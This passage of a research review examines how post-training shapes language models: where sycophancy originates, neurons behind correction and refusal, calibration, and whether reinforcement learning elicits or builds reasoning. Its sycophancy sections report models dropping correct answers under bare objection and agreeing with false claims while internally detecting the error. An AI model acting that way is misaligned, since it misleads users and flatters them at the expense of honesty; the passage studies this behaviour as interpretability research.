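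Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In that case, the weights changed by RLHF should carry it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this at each available stage of training, using 13 checkpoints of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion weights. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that a particular option was correct, and measured

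gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The answer can change to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested one 0.1, a log-probability gap of 2.1. A claim that changes these to 0.5 and 0.3 has a push of 1.6, which is too small to change the answer. The same push would change the answer of a model that started at 0.5 and 0.2, where the gap is 0.9. Counting changed answers therefore mixes the claim's effect on the model with the size of the original gap.

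Yao and colleagues found that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. Every base model gave more weight to some sources than to others, for example to a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. They made ten such comparisons on four datasets in five base models and their descendants (counting Llama 3.1 twice), and the order was the same before and after further training in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect did not depend on the source's authority, since merely mentioning an option had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of OLMo 2 in which suggested answers began to influence the model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

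Models' tendency to give way when a user disagrees has a different origin. Yao and colleagues replied to each model's answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, except Qwen2.5 on answers it held less firmly. When answers were held equally firmly, every trained model gave up correct ones more often than its base model did. The released models gave way on loosely held answers more than half the time.

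SFT was enough to produce this behaviour. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave way most often and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose with SFT, with DPO and again in the final model. Yao and colleagues also cite a study by Blank and colleagues that found most of the increase occurred at the preference stage. Preference training can therefore increase or decrease the tendency to give way, depending on the model and presumably the data, so there is no reason to expect the weights changed by DPO to affect it the same way in every model.

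If the user's reply named another answer, the trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of questions, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same claim came before the question. OLMo 2 abandoned every one of its most firmly held answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a response to evidence should depend on how sure the model was. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues instead that factual sycophancy is an ordinary use of context in which the user's view gets too much weight. In its experiments, models adopted a source's answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. That account fits deference to claims in the prompt better than it fits cases where a model drops a correct answer after an objection that gives no reason or alternative.

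A model may still represent the correct answer when it agrees with a wrong one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that factual sycophancy and lying used the same small set of attention heads in twelve open models. These heads also detected false statements, which suggests that the models registered the error and agreed anyway. Further training between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B cut sycophancy roughly tenfold without removing these heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) cautions that comparing correct with incorrect opinions is likely to find heads that track truth, whether or not they respond to the user's opinion.

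Experiments that steer a model's activations also separate accuracy from resistance to pressure from the user. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering Gemma 3 along a truth direction made its answers more accurate but barely reduced how often it gave in to the user. Steering along a sycophancy direction did the reverse. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across attention heads. Sycophancy may also have several distinct forms. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed forms in 948 situations with social pressure. A classifier that used only the text told them apart 57.8 per cent of the time, but they were perfectly separable in the model's activations from layer 14 onwards.

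### Small groups of neurons for correction and refusal

Liu and colleagues looked for feed-forward neurons that affect the first word of a reply. They scored each neuron by

importance = (effect of one unit of activation on the score gap) × (change in activation)

The score gap is the difference between the scores of two groups of words, such as "No" and "Yes". The change in activation is the difference between a neuron's activations on two versions of a prompt, such as one with a false premise and one with a true premise. If a neuron adds 0.2 to the gap in favour of "No" for each unit of activation, and its activation rises by 3 when the premise is false, its importance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The method needs two passes through the model per prompt, and an intervention then tests the neurons with the highest importance.

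In Qwen3.5 2B, 20 of about 147,000 neurons strongly affected whether the model abandoned correct answers when challenged. Liu and colleagues challenged its answers to 30 factual questions it had answered correctly. The model normally abandoned 11 of those answers, but it abandoned none when the 20 neurons were silenced.

But silencing ten neurons from the same group also cut the share of false premises the model corrected from 51.5 per cent to zero on 200 prompts. Doubling the activity of ten neurons raised the share to 88 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model question whatever was just stated, which helps when the user has made a mistake but does harm when the last statement was the model's own correct answer.

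In one example, silencing ten neurons changed the opening word of the model's answer but did not remove the fact it had stored. When told that the capital of France is London, the altered model agreed that this was correct, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris.

The evidence for such a compact group is limited. The model gave way on none of the 30 questions, but its true rate of giving way could still be as high as 10 per cent. The effect also varied greatly between models. In Qwen3 4B, silencing 50 neurons reduced the rate of giving way from 60 to 16.7 per cent. Across nine models, silencing 200 neurons reduced the gap between correcting and agreeing by anywhere from 5 per cent (SmolLM3 3B) to 81 per cent (Qwen2.5 7B). In Llama 3.2 3B the gap fell by 30 per cent, but the model still corrected all 16 false premises in the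 test. The neurons also interact. In Qwen3.5 2B, silencing one neuron changed the answer to one prompt and silencing another changed two, but silencing both changed five.

Liu and colleagues found a similar group for refusal in Qwen3 4B, with 50 neurons in the last fifth of the layers. These neurons mainly determined how the model worded a refusal, such as whether it used a set phrase or described the request as illegal. They had little effect on whether it complied with harmful requests. The neurons the method selected in Gemma 2 9B had no effect, so this arrangement isn't common to all models.

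They propose that such groups form where RLHF works against a tendency from pretraining, such as the tendency to agree. Of the eight behaviours they tested in Qwen3 4B, including factual recall and mathematics, only refusal and the correction of false premises depended on the neurons they found. It is uncertain whether the explanation applies to giving way under challenge, since the base models that Yao and colleagues tested mostly kept their answers after a bare objection.

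Liu and colleagues suggest that RLHF routes new signals through neurons that pretraining built. They found no overlap between 50 such neurons and the largest weight changes, but this could not test the suggestion. It is plausible because changed attention heads could bring more information about a false premise to the start of the reply, activating an unchanged neuron that detects it. DPO similarly reduced the activity of toxic neurons in GPT-2 through small changes in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues add that the base version of Qwen2.5 7B already favoured refusing words on harmful requests, and that training roughly quadrupled the gap.

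One could test whether training reroutes signals in this way by restoring the old attention weights and leaving the feed-forward weights unchanged. If it does, restoring them should make the neurons less active and weaken the behaviour too.

### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Yao and colleagues found that post-training widened the log-probability gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of their four datasets. In Tülu 3, the gap grew during SFT and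 DPO but not during the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

Entropy neurons are one possible cause. Each of these neurons, found in the last feed-forward block, adds a large vector to the residual stream. This vector barely changes the relative scores of tokens directly, but it makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation step shrinks everything in it. Suppose the only two possible tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88 per cent. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the residual stream, normalisation halves the scores to 2 and 1. The first token still ranks higher, but its probability falls to 73 per cent. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Removing them reduced the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by over 3 per cent, while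 the prediction loss changed by only 0.1 per cent.

Du and colleagues used output weights to identify the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model. In all five pairs of models, at least eight of the ten were the same before and after training, and their measurements were almost identical. They concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

The test does not support a conclusion that strong. The method for identifying entropy neurons uses only their output weights and the unembedding matrix, so it would identify the same neurons even if training had made them much less active, as DPO did with the toxic neurons in GPT-2. Measuring the entropy neurons' activations on the same questions before and after training would show whether their activity changed.

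The training objective may make a model more confident without acting on any special neurons. Suppose that 70 per cent of the training examples favour answer A and 30 per cent favour B, and that the model starts at even odds. SFT has its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. DPO has its lowest loss when

β × (rise in the log-odds of A over B) = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

With β at 0.05, the log-odds have to rise by about 17, which would make A more than 20 million times as likely as B. Training normally stops long before that point, but the objective keeps pushing the model beyond 70 per cent.

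*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared the methods on identical data, starting from an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B and using that value of β for DPO. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, but both DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO pairs always ranked the correct label above a wrong one or an empty reply, so the objective kept rewarding a larger gap between them. The comparison supports the explanation based on the objective but does not show how much overconfidence comes from human preferences.

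The confidence a model expresses in words may depend on other components. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced exaggerated verbal confidence in two small instruction-tuned models to a compact set of components in the middle and late layers that was largely the same across datasets. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that many shared features contributed to expressions of certainty, whereas a small, dedicated group produced expressions of uncertainty. The model sounded confident whenever that group was not active enough. RLHF could therefore make a model sound more certain by weakening a few features that express uncertainty, even if its token probabilities stayed the same.

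## Reasoning

Most of the evidence on how reinforcement learning (RL) improves reasoning comes from training with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics problems, not from human feedback. Many of the experiments also apply RL directly to a base model, whereas RLHF normally follows supervised fine-tuning. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of what human feedback changes.

Some RLVR experiments find that models differ most from their base models at the start of a reply. This pattern may carry over to RLHF, since Lin and colleagues found the same in chat models. Tiny changes can improve reasoning, but this finding is less likely to carry over, because correctness is a single goal, while preference data reward tone, length, formatting and much else, often in ways that depend on the request.

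There are two main hypotheses about why accuracy rises. The construction hypothesis is that training builds new mechanisms, such as attention heads that check intermediate results. The elicitation hypothesis is that the base model already has these mechanisms but seldom uses them, and training makes it use them more often. If elicitation is right, a small intervention that contains no mathematics should bring the base model's accuracy close to the trained model's. If construction is right, the intervention should fail, and the trained model should depend on components that did little before training. One training run could also do some of each.

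### Openings that make a base model reason

Suppose a model answers prompt x with an opening c and a continuation y. The probability of the whole response is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

RL can raise accuracy by making good openings more likely (the first factor) or by improving what follows them (the second). Wang and colleagues, whose edit to a base model's weights made an opening phrase more likely, also measured the two effects separately.

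They first searched for openings that help base models. They took the 20 two-token openings that a model was most likely to produce and chose the one that most often led to the same final answer across repeated attempts at each of 30 problems. For Olmo 3 7B, this was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". Starting every response this way raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500) from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with RL. For Qwen3 14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent, the same as after RL.

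RL made these openings more common, from 14 to 65 per cent of responses in Olmo and from 4 to 58 per cent in Qwen. When the base and RL models read the same text, their predictions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly afterwards.

Wang and colleagues then made hybrid texts in which one of the two Olmo models wrote everything up to the first blank line plus two more tokens, and the other wrote the rest.

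| Model for the opening | Model for the rest | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 | 4,625 |
| Base | RL | 43.7 | 8,380 |
| RL | RL | 75.1 | 9,408 |
| RL | Base | 77.7 | 6,831 |

The RL model's opening is enough to produce the whole 33.4-point improvement. Once a response has begun well, the base model solves these problems at least as often as the RL model.

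The 43.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence that RL left the rest of the process unchanged. Base responses often begin with a one-line answer. If that line comes before the first blank line, the "opening" contains the answer, and when the answer is wrong, the RL model has to continue from the mistake. The RL model may also have had little practice with such openings, because it learns from its own responses, which begin this way less often as training proceeds.

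Length does not explain why the good openings help. With some other openings, Olmo's responses were about twice as long as with "Okay", but less accurate than with no fixed opening. The "Okay" opening also still helped when Wang and colleagues cut all responses to the same length.

The opening's effect came from the training data. "Okay" starts 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data, a selected mixture of text used late in pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and repeated the mid-training. Starting responses with "Chicken" then gave 37.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.4 per cent with the unedited data.

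This supports elicitation, but it also shows how much a "base" model may have learned about reasoning before RL. Olmo had already been trained on many worked-out solutions. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried was effective in Llama 3.1 8B, so the ability to reason when given an opening may depend on training with such solutions.

### Singular directions of the update

Wang and colleagues also examined the weights that RL changed. They trained Olmo 3 7B with GRPO using a rank-64 LoRA, then applied SVD to the updates of the matrices that write to the residual stream.

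In the last feed-forward block, the two largest rank-1 pieces made up 55.9 per cent of the update's squared norm. Multiplying their write directions by the unembedding matrix gave high scores to variants of "Okay" and to paragraph breaks. Other openings, such as "The", scored among the lowest.

A large piece can still have little effect if the input does not point along its read direction. For each piece, Wang and colleagues therefore measured its average activity at the point where the response begins:

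fᵢ = average of (σᵢ vᵢ · h)²

where h is the input to the matrix, and σᵢ and vᵢ are the piece's size and read direction. They then estimated how many pieces were active with the participation ratio:

(f₁ + f₂ + …)² / (f₁² + f₂² + …)

If two pieces are equally active and the rest are inactive, the ratio is 2. If their activities are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2. Across the layers, the ratio averaged 1.62 for the feed-forward updates and 1.56 for the attention updates, although each update could have had up to 64 active pieces. In the second half of the network, the most active pieces mostly promoted "Okay" and line breaks.

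A recognisable function of the changed weights is therefore to produce the opening of a response. But this analysis covers only the opening, so other parts of the update could matter later, for instance when the model checks its work. It also describes a LoRA update, and an update to all the weights might be less concentrated.

The weight edit, which raised accuracy about as much as supplying the opening did, changed only the last feed-forward matrix, in proportion to

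G C⁻¹

where G is the gradient of the opening's log-probability, averaged over ten problems, and C is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ protects the model's other behaviour. If ordinary text has inputs with 100 times the average squared size along one direction, the edit along that direction is a hundredth as large. Wang and colleagues scaled the edit until the opening had a probability of 0.95.

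### Steering a base model at the right moments

A single opening may not be the only cue that a model needs. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model could reason if a trained model told it when to take each kind of step. They:

1. trained a small sparse autoencoder on the trained model's average activations over each sentence, which sorted its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result;
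2. trained one vector per category that, when added to the base model's activations, made it more likely to write what the trained model would have written;
3. let the base model write a solution while the trained model read along;
4. wherever the two models disagreed on the next token, identified the category from the trained model's activations and added that category's vector to the base model's.

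The base model's own weights never changed. These are some of the results on MATH-500:

| Base model | Training of the other model | Base accuracy (%) | Steered base accuracy (%) | Trained accuracy (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
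| Qwen2.5 32B | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

Steering closed an average of 76 per cent of the gap across three mathematics tests for four models trained with RL. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 per cent for distillation, which is SFT on another model's reasoning. That average appears to include one model trained with both SFT and RL, and the four models trained only by distillation average about 8 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones.

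The choice of vector mattered. In two of the RL-trained pairs, steering closed about 77 per cent of the gap, but only 20 to 28 per cent when the category was random. With random vectors, the base model did worse than with no steering.

Still, the trained model contributes more than timing. Recognising that a calculation needs checking is arguably part of reasoning, and the steered model relies on the trained model for that judgement. Venhoff and colleagues point out that a few vectors, applied to 5 to 12 per cent of tokens, cannot convey an answer. The steered model is therefore not copying the trained model's solution, but it could still be copying good decisions about what to do next. They also acknowledge that the low figures for distillation could mean their method found poor vectors for those models.

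### Attention heads that emerge in training

The main evidence for construction comes from attention heads that seem to become important during training. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to its output and kept the strongest connections as a circuit. They called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

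They tested the emergent heads in two distilled models by setting the output of 5 to 10 heads to zero. For comparison, they did the same to heads found only in the original model's circuit and to heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The scores are percentages on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA's science questions and the AMC, another mathematics competition.

| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
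|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, original model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, original model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B, trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Removing the emergent heads lowered all four scores in the smaller model, as construction predicts, but raised three of the four in the larger model. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so a change of 3.3 points is one problem. The collapse after removing the trivia heads shows that a large drop can come from general damage rather than the loss of a reasoning mechanism.

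Distillation is a form of SFT, so these results do not describe RL. In a separate GRPO run on a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion weights, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated, and only a small set remained at the end. Park and colleagues strengthened or weakened these heads in the original model, rather than removing them from the trained one. Multiplying the output of one early set by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56 to 60, but halving it raised the score to 63. Because both changes raised the MATH score, the heads' role in mathematics is unclear, although halving their output lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3.

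The circuits may also reflect how a response begins. To build a circuit for the reasoning model, Park and colleagues contrasted its typical opening, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with one from the original model, such as "To determine". The emergent heads could therefore be responding to the style of the opening. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways, whereas SFT and distillation add new ones. Venhoff and colleagues describe the same difference between the training methods.

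### One leading direction per matrix

If RL mainly elicits existing abilities, a small change to the weights might be enough. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, using updates from ordinary RL that had changed all the weights. They applied SVD to each matrix's update, kept only the largest rank-1 component, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model.

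Across a range of models and RL algorithms, the resulting models averaged 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy. Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99 per cent of the gains, but, as with Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts, the figure overstates the share of the gain because it includes accuracy the models had before training. SFT and distillation needed many more directions.

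This result shows that most directions in an RL update can be unnecessary for the gain, even if the update has nearly full rank. But Cai and colleagues enlarged the largest piece to match the length of the whole update. If that piece accounts for a quarter of the update's squared size, its length is half the update's, so they would double it. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can produce the gain when enlarged, but not that it produced most of the gain at its original strength. Accuracy was highest at about 0.7 times the enlarged size.

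Several of the other large pieces also improved reasoning when Cai and colleagues added each one alone. The update therefore appears redundant, and removing the leading direction from a trained model might do little harm.

An update reduced to one direction per matrix can still change every weight in the matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this rank-1 change takes only 8,192 numbers to specify but can alter all 16.8 million weights. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, the reduced update still reaches every layer because it covers all 196 attention and feed-forward matrices.

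### Training only a vector in each layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used RL to train one constant vector per layer and left all the original weights unchanged. The model adds this vector to the residual stream at every token position. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, that makes 131,072 trained numbers.

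The table gives accuracy, in per cent, after training on MATH and testing on 500 other problems from it.

| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The vectors produced most of the improvement in every model and beat ordinary training in one. Sinii and colleagues take this as support for elicitation, assuming that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. This is plausible but not certain, because later layers are non-linear and a constant shift could activate neurons in new combinations.

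Much of the improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. Training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and written inside a box, a mathematical formatting convention. With a different prompt and grading method, Venhoff and colleagues measured the same untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B at 39.1 per cent on MATH-500 and Llama 3.1 8B at 32.3 per cent. The Llama score is higher than the one in the table after full training. The base models could evidently solve many of these problems already, and training probably taught them to present answers in the required form.

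*Label-free steering* (2026) extends the approach to rewards that contain no correct answers. It trains about 100,000 bias parameters by rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, and reports that this works for text, images and audio. Such a reward gives the model no outside information about mathematics, so the result again fits the view that training elicits existing abilities better than the view that it builds new ones.

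### What the trained vectors do

To find out how the vectors work, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector in one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed over half the gap between the base model and full training. No later layer can process this vector, so it acts directly on the token scores. It mostly made the response more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt, without any vector, raised average accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the benefit was smaller.

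The value of an opening depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried the opening "To" on the same Qwen model with a different prompt and gained only two to three points on MATH-500. The model already scored 63 per cent without it, which left fewer wrong answers to correct.

A vector in the second-last layer changed more than the first word. It made the Qwen model prefer words such as "calculations" to "solution", which may prevent it from finishing too early, and made line breaks and the marks that begin Python comments more likely. The vector acted mainly through the feed-forward block and the output matrix. Over half of the gain remained when Sinii and colleagues added the vector after the last attention block instead of before it. Supplying it to the value matrix of a single attention head recovered the rest. This works like a bias on the value matrix, so the vector did not need to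 change how information moved between tokens.

### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the smallest successful change in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, by adjusting just 13 parameters, which occupy 26 bytes. On harder tests, they kept 90 per cent of the improvement with a thousandth of the trained parameters. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

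They call the method TinyLoRA. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes a close variant, in which the change to matrix m is

ΔWₘ = Uₘ Σₘ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vₘᵀ

Uₘ, Σₘ and Vₘ contain the two leading singular directions and values of the pretrained matrix, and the Ps are random 2 × 2 matrices, drawn separately for each m. Training changes only the coefficients v₁, v₂ and so on. Every attention and feed-forward matrix shares these coefficients, so adjusting one changes weights throughout the network.

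Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, too few to store methods for solving mathematics problems. Those methods must come from the frozen weights, which is strong evidence for elicitation on GSM8K. However, GSM8K leaves limited room for improvement, because Venhoff and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5 7B already scored 71.5 per cent.

### Where an ordinary run puts the function

These experiments show that a small change, to a last-layer vector or to 13 coefficients, can be enough to improve reasoning, but they don't establish that ordinary RL stores reasoning there.

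Suppose the score for "Okay" has to rise by 4 before the model usually starts with it. A vector in the last layer can add all 4 points. Ordinary training might instead add 0.125 in each of 32 layers. Restoring the last layer's old weights would then lower the score by only 0.125, and the model would still begin with "Okay".

Many different changes to a model are each enough to improve its reasoning. Random masks also worked for small models, and Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained in almost any one layer improved accuracy. The vectors from different layers had distinct effects. By the time an early vector's effect reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there. Finding a change that is enough to improve reasoning therefore doesn't show where in the model reasoning is located.

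TinyLoRA shows the problem most clearly. It can change the pretrained matrices only along their leading singular directions, and Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary RL leaves those directions almost unchanged. The two methods probably reach similar accuracy by changing different parts of the weights.

The leading directions that Cai and colleagues tested are better evidence about location because they come from ordinary updates. But every matrix contributes one, and Cai and colleagues report no test that removes these directions from the trained model. Such a test would show whether the gain depends on them or whether the rest of the update can replace them.

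### Weights for reasoning or for starting to reason

For Olmo 3 and the Qwen models, the evidence suggests that the changed weights help the model start reasoning. The clearest evidence comes from an Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights, which Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO. It scored 89.7 per cent on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training, but only 54.3 per cent with another prompt. Supplying a good opening raised the second score to 92.4 per cent, and the base model reached 91.5 per cent with a similar opening. RL had mainly taught the model to begin well after its training prompt.

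Restoring such weights to their pre-RLHF values would probably stop the model from starting to reason on its own, but it could still reason if the user wrote the first few words of the reasoning. A researcher who looked only at the drop in accuracy might wrongly conclude that the weights contained the ability to reason.

On harder problems, the "Okay" opening accounts for only part of the gain from RL. Olmo 3 7B scored 12.0 per cent on AIME 2024 unaided, 23.3 per cent with the opening and 35.2 per cent after RL, so the opening produced about half of the gain. On AIME 2025, it produced 60 per cent of the gain. The rest may come from better decisions later in the solution, as Venhoff and colleagues propose, or from new abilities. These shares are rough because the tests have so few problems, but they suggest that RL changes more than the first few words.

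Elicitation is also a less convincing explanation for distilled models, because base models could rarely match them even with steering. If a developer distils a model and then applies RL, the weight changes from distillation may therefore add new reasoning steps, while those from RL may mostly control how the model uses them.

Wang and colleagues studied refusal, which human feedback often trains, by giving the base version of Olmo 3 7B unsafe requests and harmless requests that sounded unsafe. When its responses began with "I'm sorry", the model refused many of the harmless requests too. When they began with "Okay,", 42.4 per cent of its responses to unsafe requests contained harmful content, but with a full stop and a blank line before "Okay", the figure was 0.2 per cent. The base model could already respond in very different ways, depending on a small change in the opening.

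Preference training could therefore alter refusals or politeness largely through the first few tokens. Researchers could test this by having a model's SFT and DPO checkpoints continue each other's openings, as Wang and colleagues did for mathematics. If the SFT checkpoint stayed as polite as the DPO checkpoint after a DPO opening, the weights changed by DPO would mainly serve to start a polite response. If its politeness faded after the first sentence, those weights would also be needed to sustain it.

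## Targeted interventions on the changed weights

Balashov suggested that knowing what the changed weights do would allow more targeted interventions. Developers can already edit, combine and freeze weights. Some of these operations require knowing which weights perform which functions, while others require only two models that behave differently.

### The operations

As before, θ⁰ and θ¹ are the weights before and after RLHF. Here Δ is the whole update and m is a mask of the chosen weights.

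| Intervention | New weights |
|---|---|
| Scale or remove part of an update | θ¹ − (1 − α) × m × Δ |
| Add the difference between two fine-tuned models | θ¹ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻) |
| Freeze chosen weights in later training | θ¹ + (1 − m) × (training step), repeated |
| Merge models A and B, trained from the same parent | θ⁰ + α(Δ_A + Δ_B) |

Suppose RLHF moved a chosen weight from 0.020 to 0.026. Setting α to 0.5 in the first operation gives 0.023, and setting it to 0 restores 0.020. Rounding limits how finely a developer can scale an update. If RLHF moved a weight by a single bfloat16 step, bfloat16 has no value halfway between the old and new weights, so storing the halfway value requires a more precise number format.

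In the merging operation, an α of 0.5 gives the plain average of the two models' weights.

### Weight arithmetic

In the second operation, θ⁺ and θ⁻ come from training two copies of one model on opposite examples, such as courteous and curt replies to the same prompts. Subtracting θ⁻ from θ⁺ cancels the changes both copies share, and doesn't require knowing what any single weight does. If the courteous copy's update is (3, 1, 2) and the curt copy's is (3, 1, −2), the difference is (0, 0, 4). The shared 3 and 1 might reflect the topics and format common to both datasets.

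In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used a simpler version that subtracts the starting model instead of an opposite one. They used SFT to train ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues showing a high or low level of one of five personality traits. A GPT model then scored each version's answers to a 44-item personality interview from 1 to 5. For agreeableness, the trait closest to politeness, the starting model scored 4.24, and the high and low versions scored 4.69 and 1.33.

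Adding these updates back at different strengths moved agreeableness scores between 1.1 and 4.9, while amplifying or suppressing the activations of neurons linked to the trait moved them only between 3.0 and 4.2. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, stayed stable when Sun, Baek and Kim added one trait at a time, but dropped when they added all five with strengths that summed to more than 2.

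When five traits were requested at once, describing them in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.83 between the requested and measured levels, compared with 0.65 for the best merging method and 0.43 for the neuron edits. Weight arithmetic did about as well as prompting (0.30 against 0.29) when traits were measured by word use in a short self-description. We also can't tell from a stable AlpacaEval score whether a less agreeable model refuses more often or gets more facts wrong.

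Adding a vector to the activations shifts them by the same amount for every input, whereas changing a weight matrix by ΔW adds ΔW × x to its output, an amount that depends on the input x. A weight edit could therefore add an apology only after complaints, which a fixed vector cannot do. However, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) argues that each method can express functions the other cannot.

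A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), calls it an open question whether changing weights or changing activations works better in practice. It cites one comparison in which changing weights controlled the model more effectively but reduced output quality more. Prompting is a strong baseline for either method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested activation methods on two models and found that none had a stronger effect than a prompt without also causing more side effects.

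### Merging models trained by RL

Wu and colleagues found that merging makes models trained by RLVR less accurate. This would be unexpected if each skill had its own small set of weights, because two sparse updates would then seldom change the same weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two mathematics tests and on HumanEval, a programming test. The last column shows results for a method they designed for RL models.

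| Parent models | Test | Parents | Averaged weights | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two RL, 7B | GSM8K | 87.3 and 90.8 | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| Two RL, 7B | MATH | 72.5 and 80.1 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| Two SFT, 7B | GSM8K | 86.8 and 86.2 | 94.2 | – |
| Two SFT, 7B | MATH | 71.5 and 45.5 | 71.9 | – |
| Two SFT, 1.5B | GSM8K | 60.1 and 76.6 | 70.1 | – |
| Two SFT, 1.5B | MATH | 40.8 and 57.2 | 45.3 | – |
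| RL for mathematics and RL for code, 1.5B | HumanEval | 32.9 and 36.6 | 15.2 | 30.9 |

Both RL parents started from a 7B model that scored 86.0 on GSM8K and 71.5 on MATH, so averaging them produced a model worse than the one they started from. If halving each update had halved its effect, the average would have kept about half of each gain.

Wu and colleagues think that averaging two nearly orthogonal updates loses the fragile shortcut each run found. They support this with a two-dimensional map of activations on GSM8K prompts. The merged SFT model fell on a broad ridge between its parents, where activations were common. The merged RL model fell in an unstable region beside a narrow peak.

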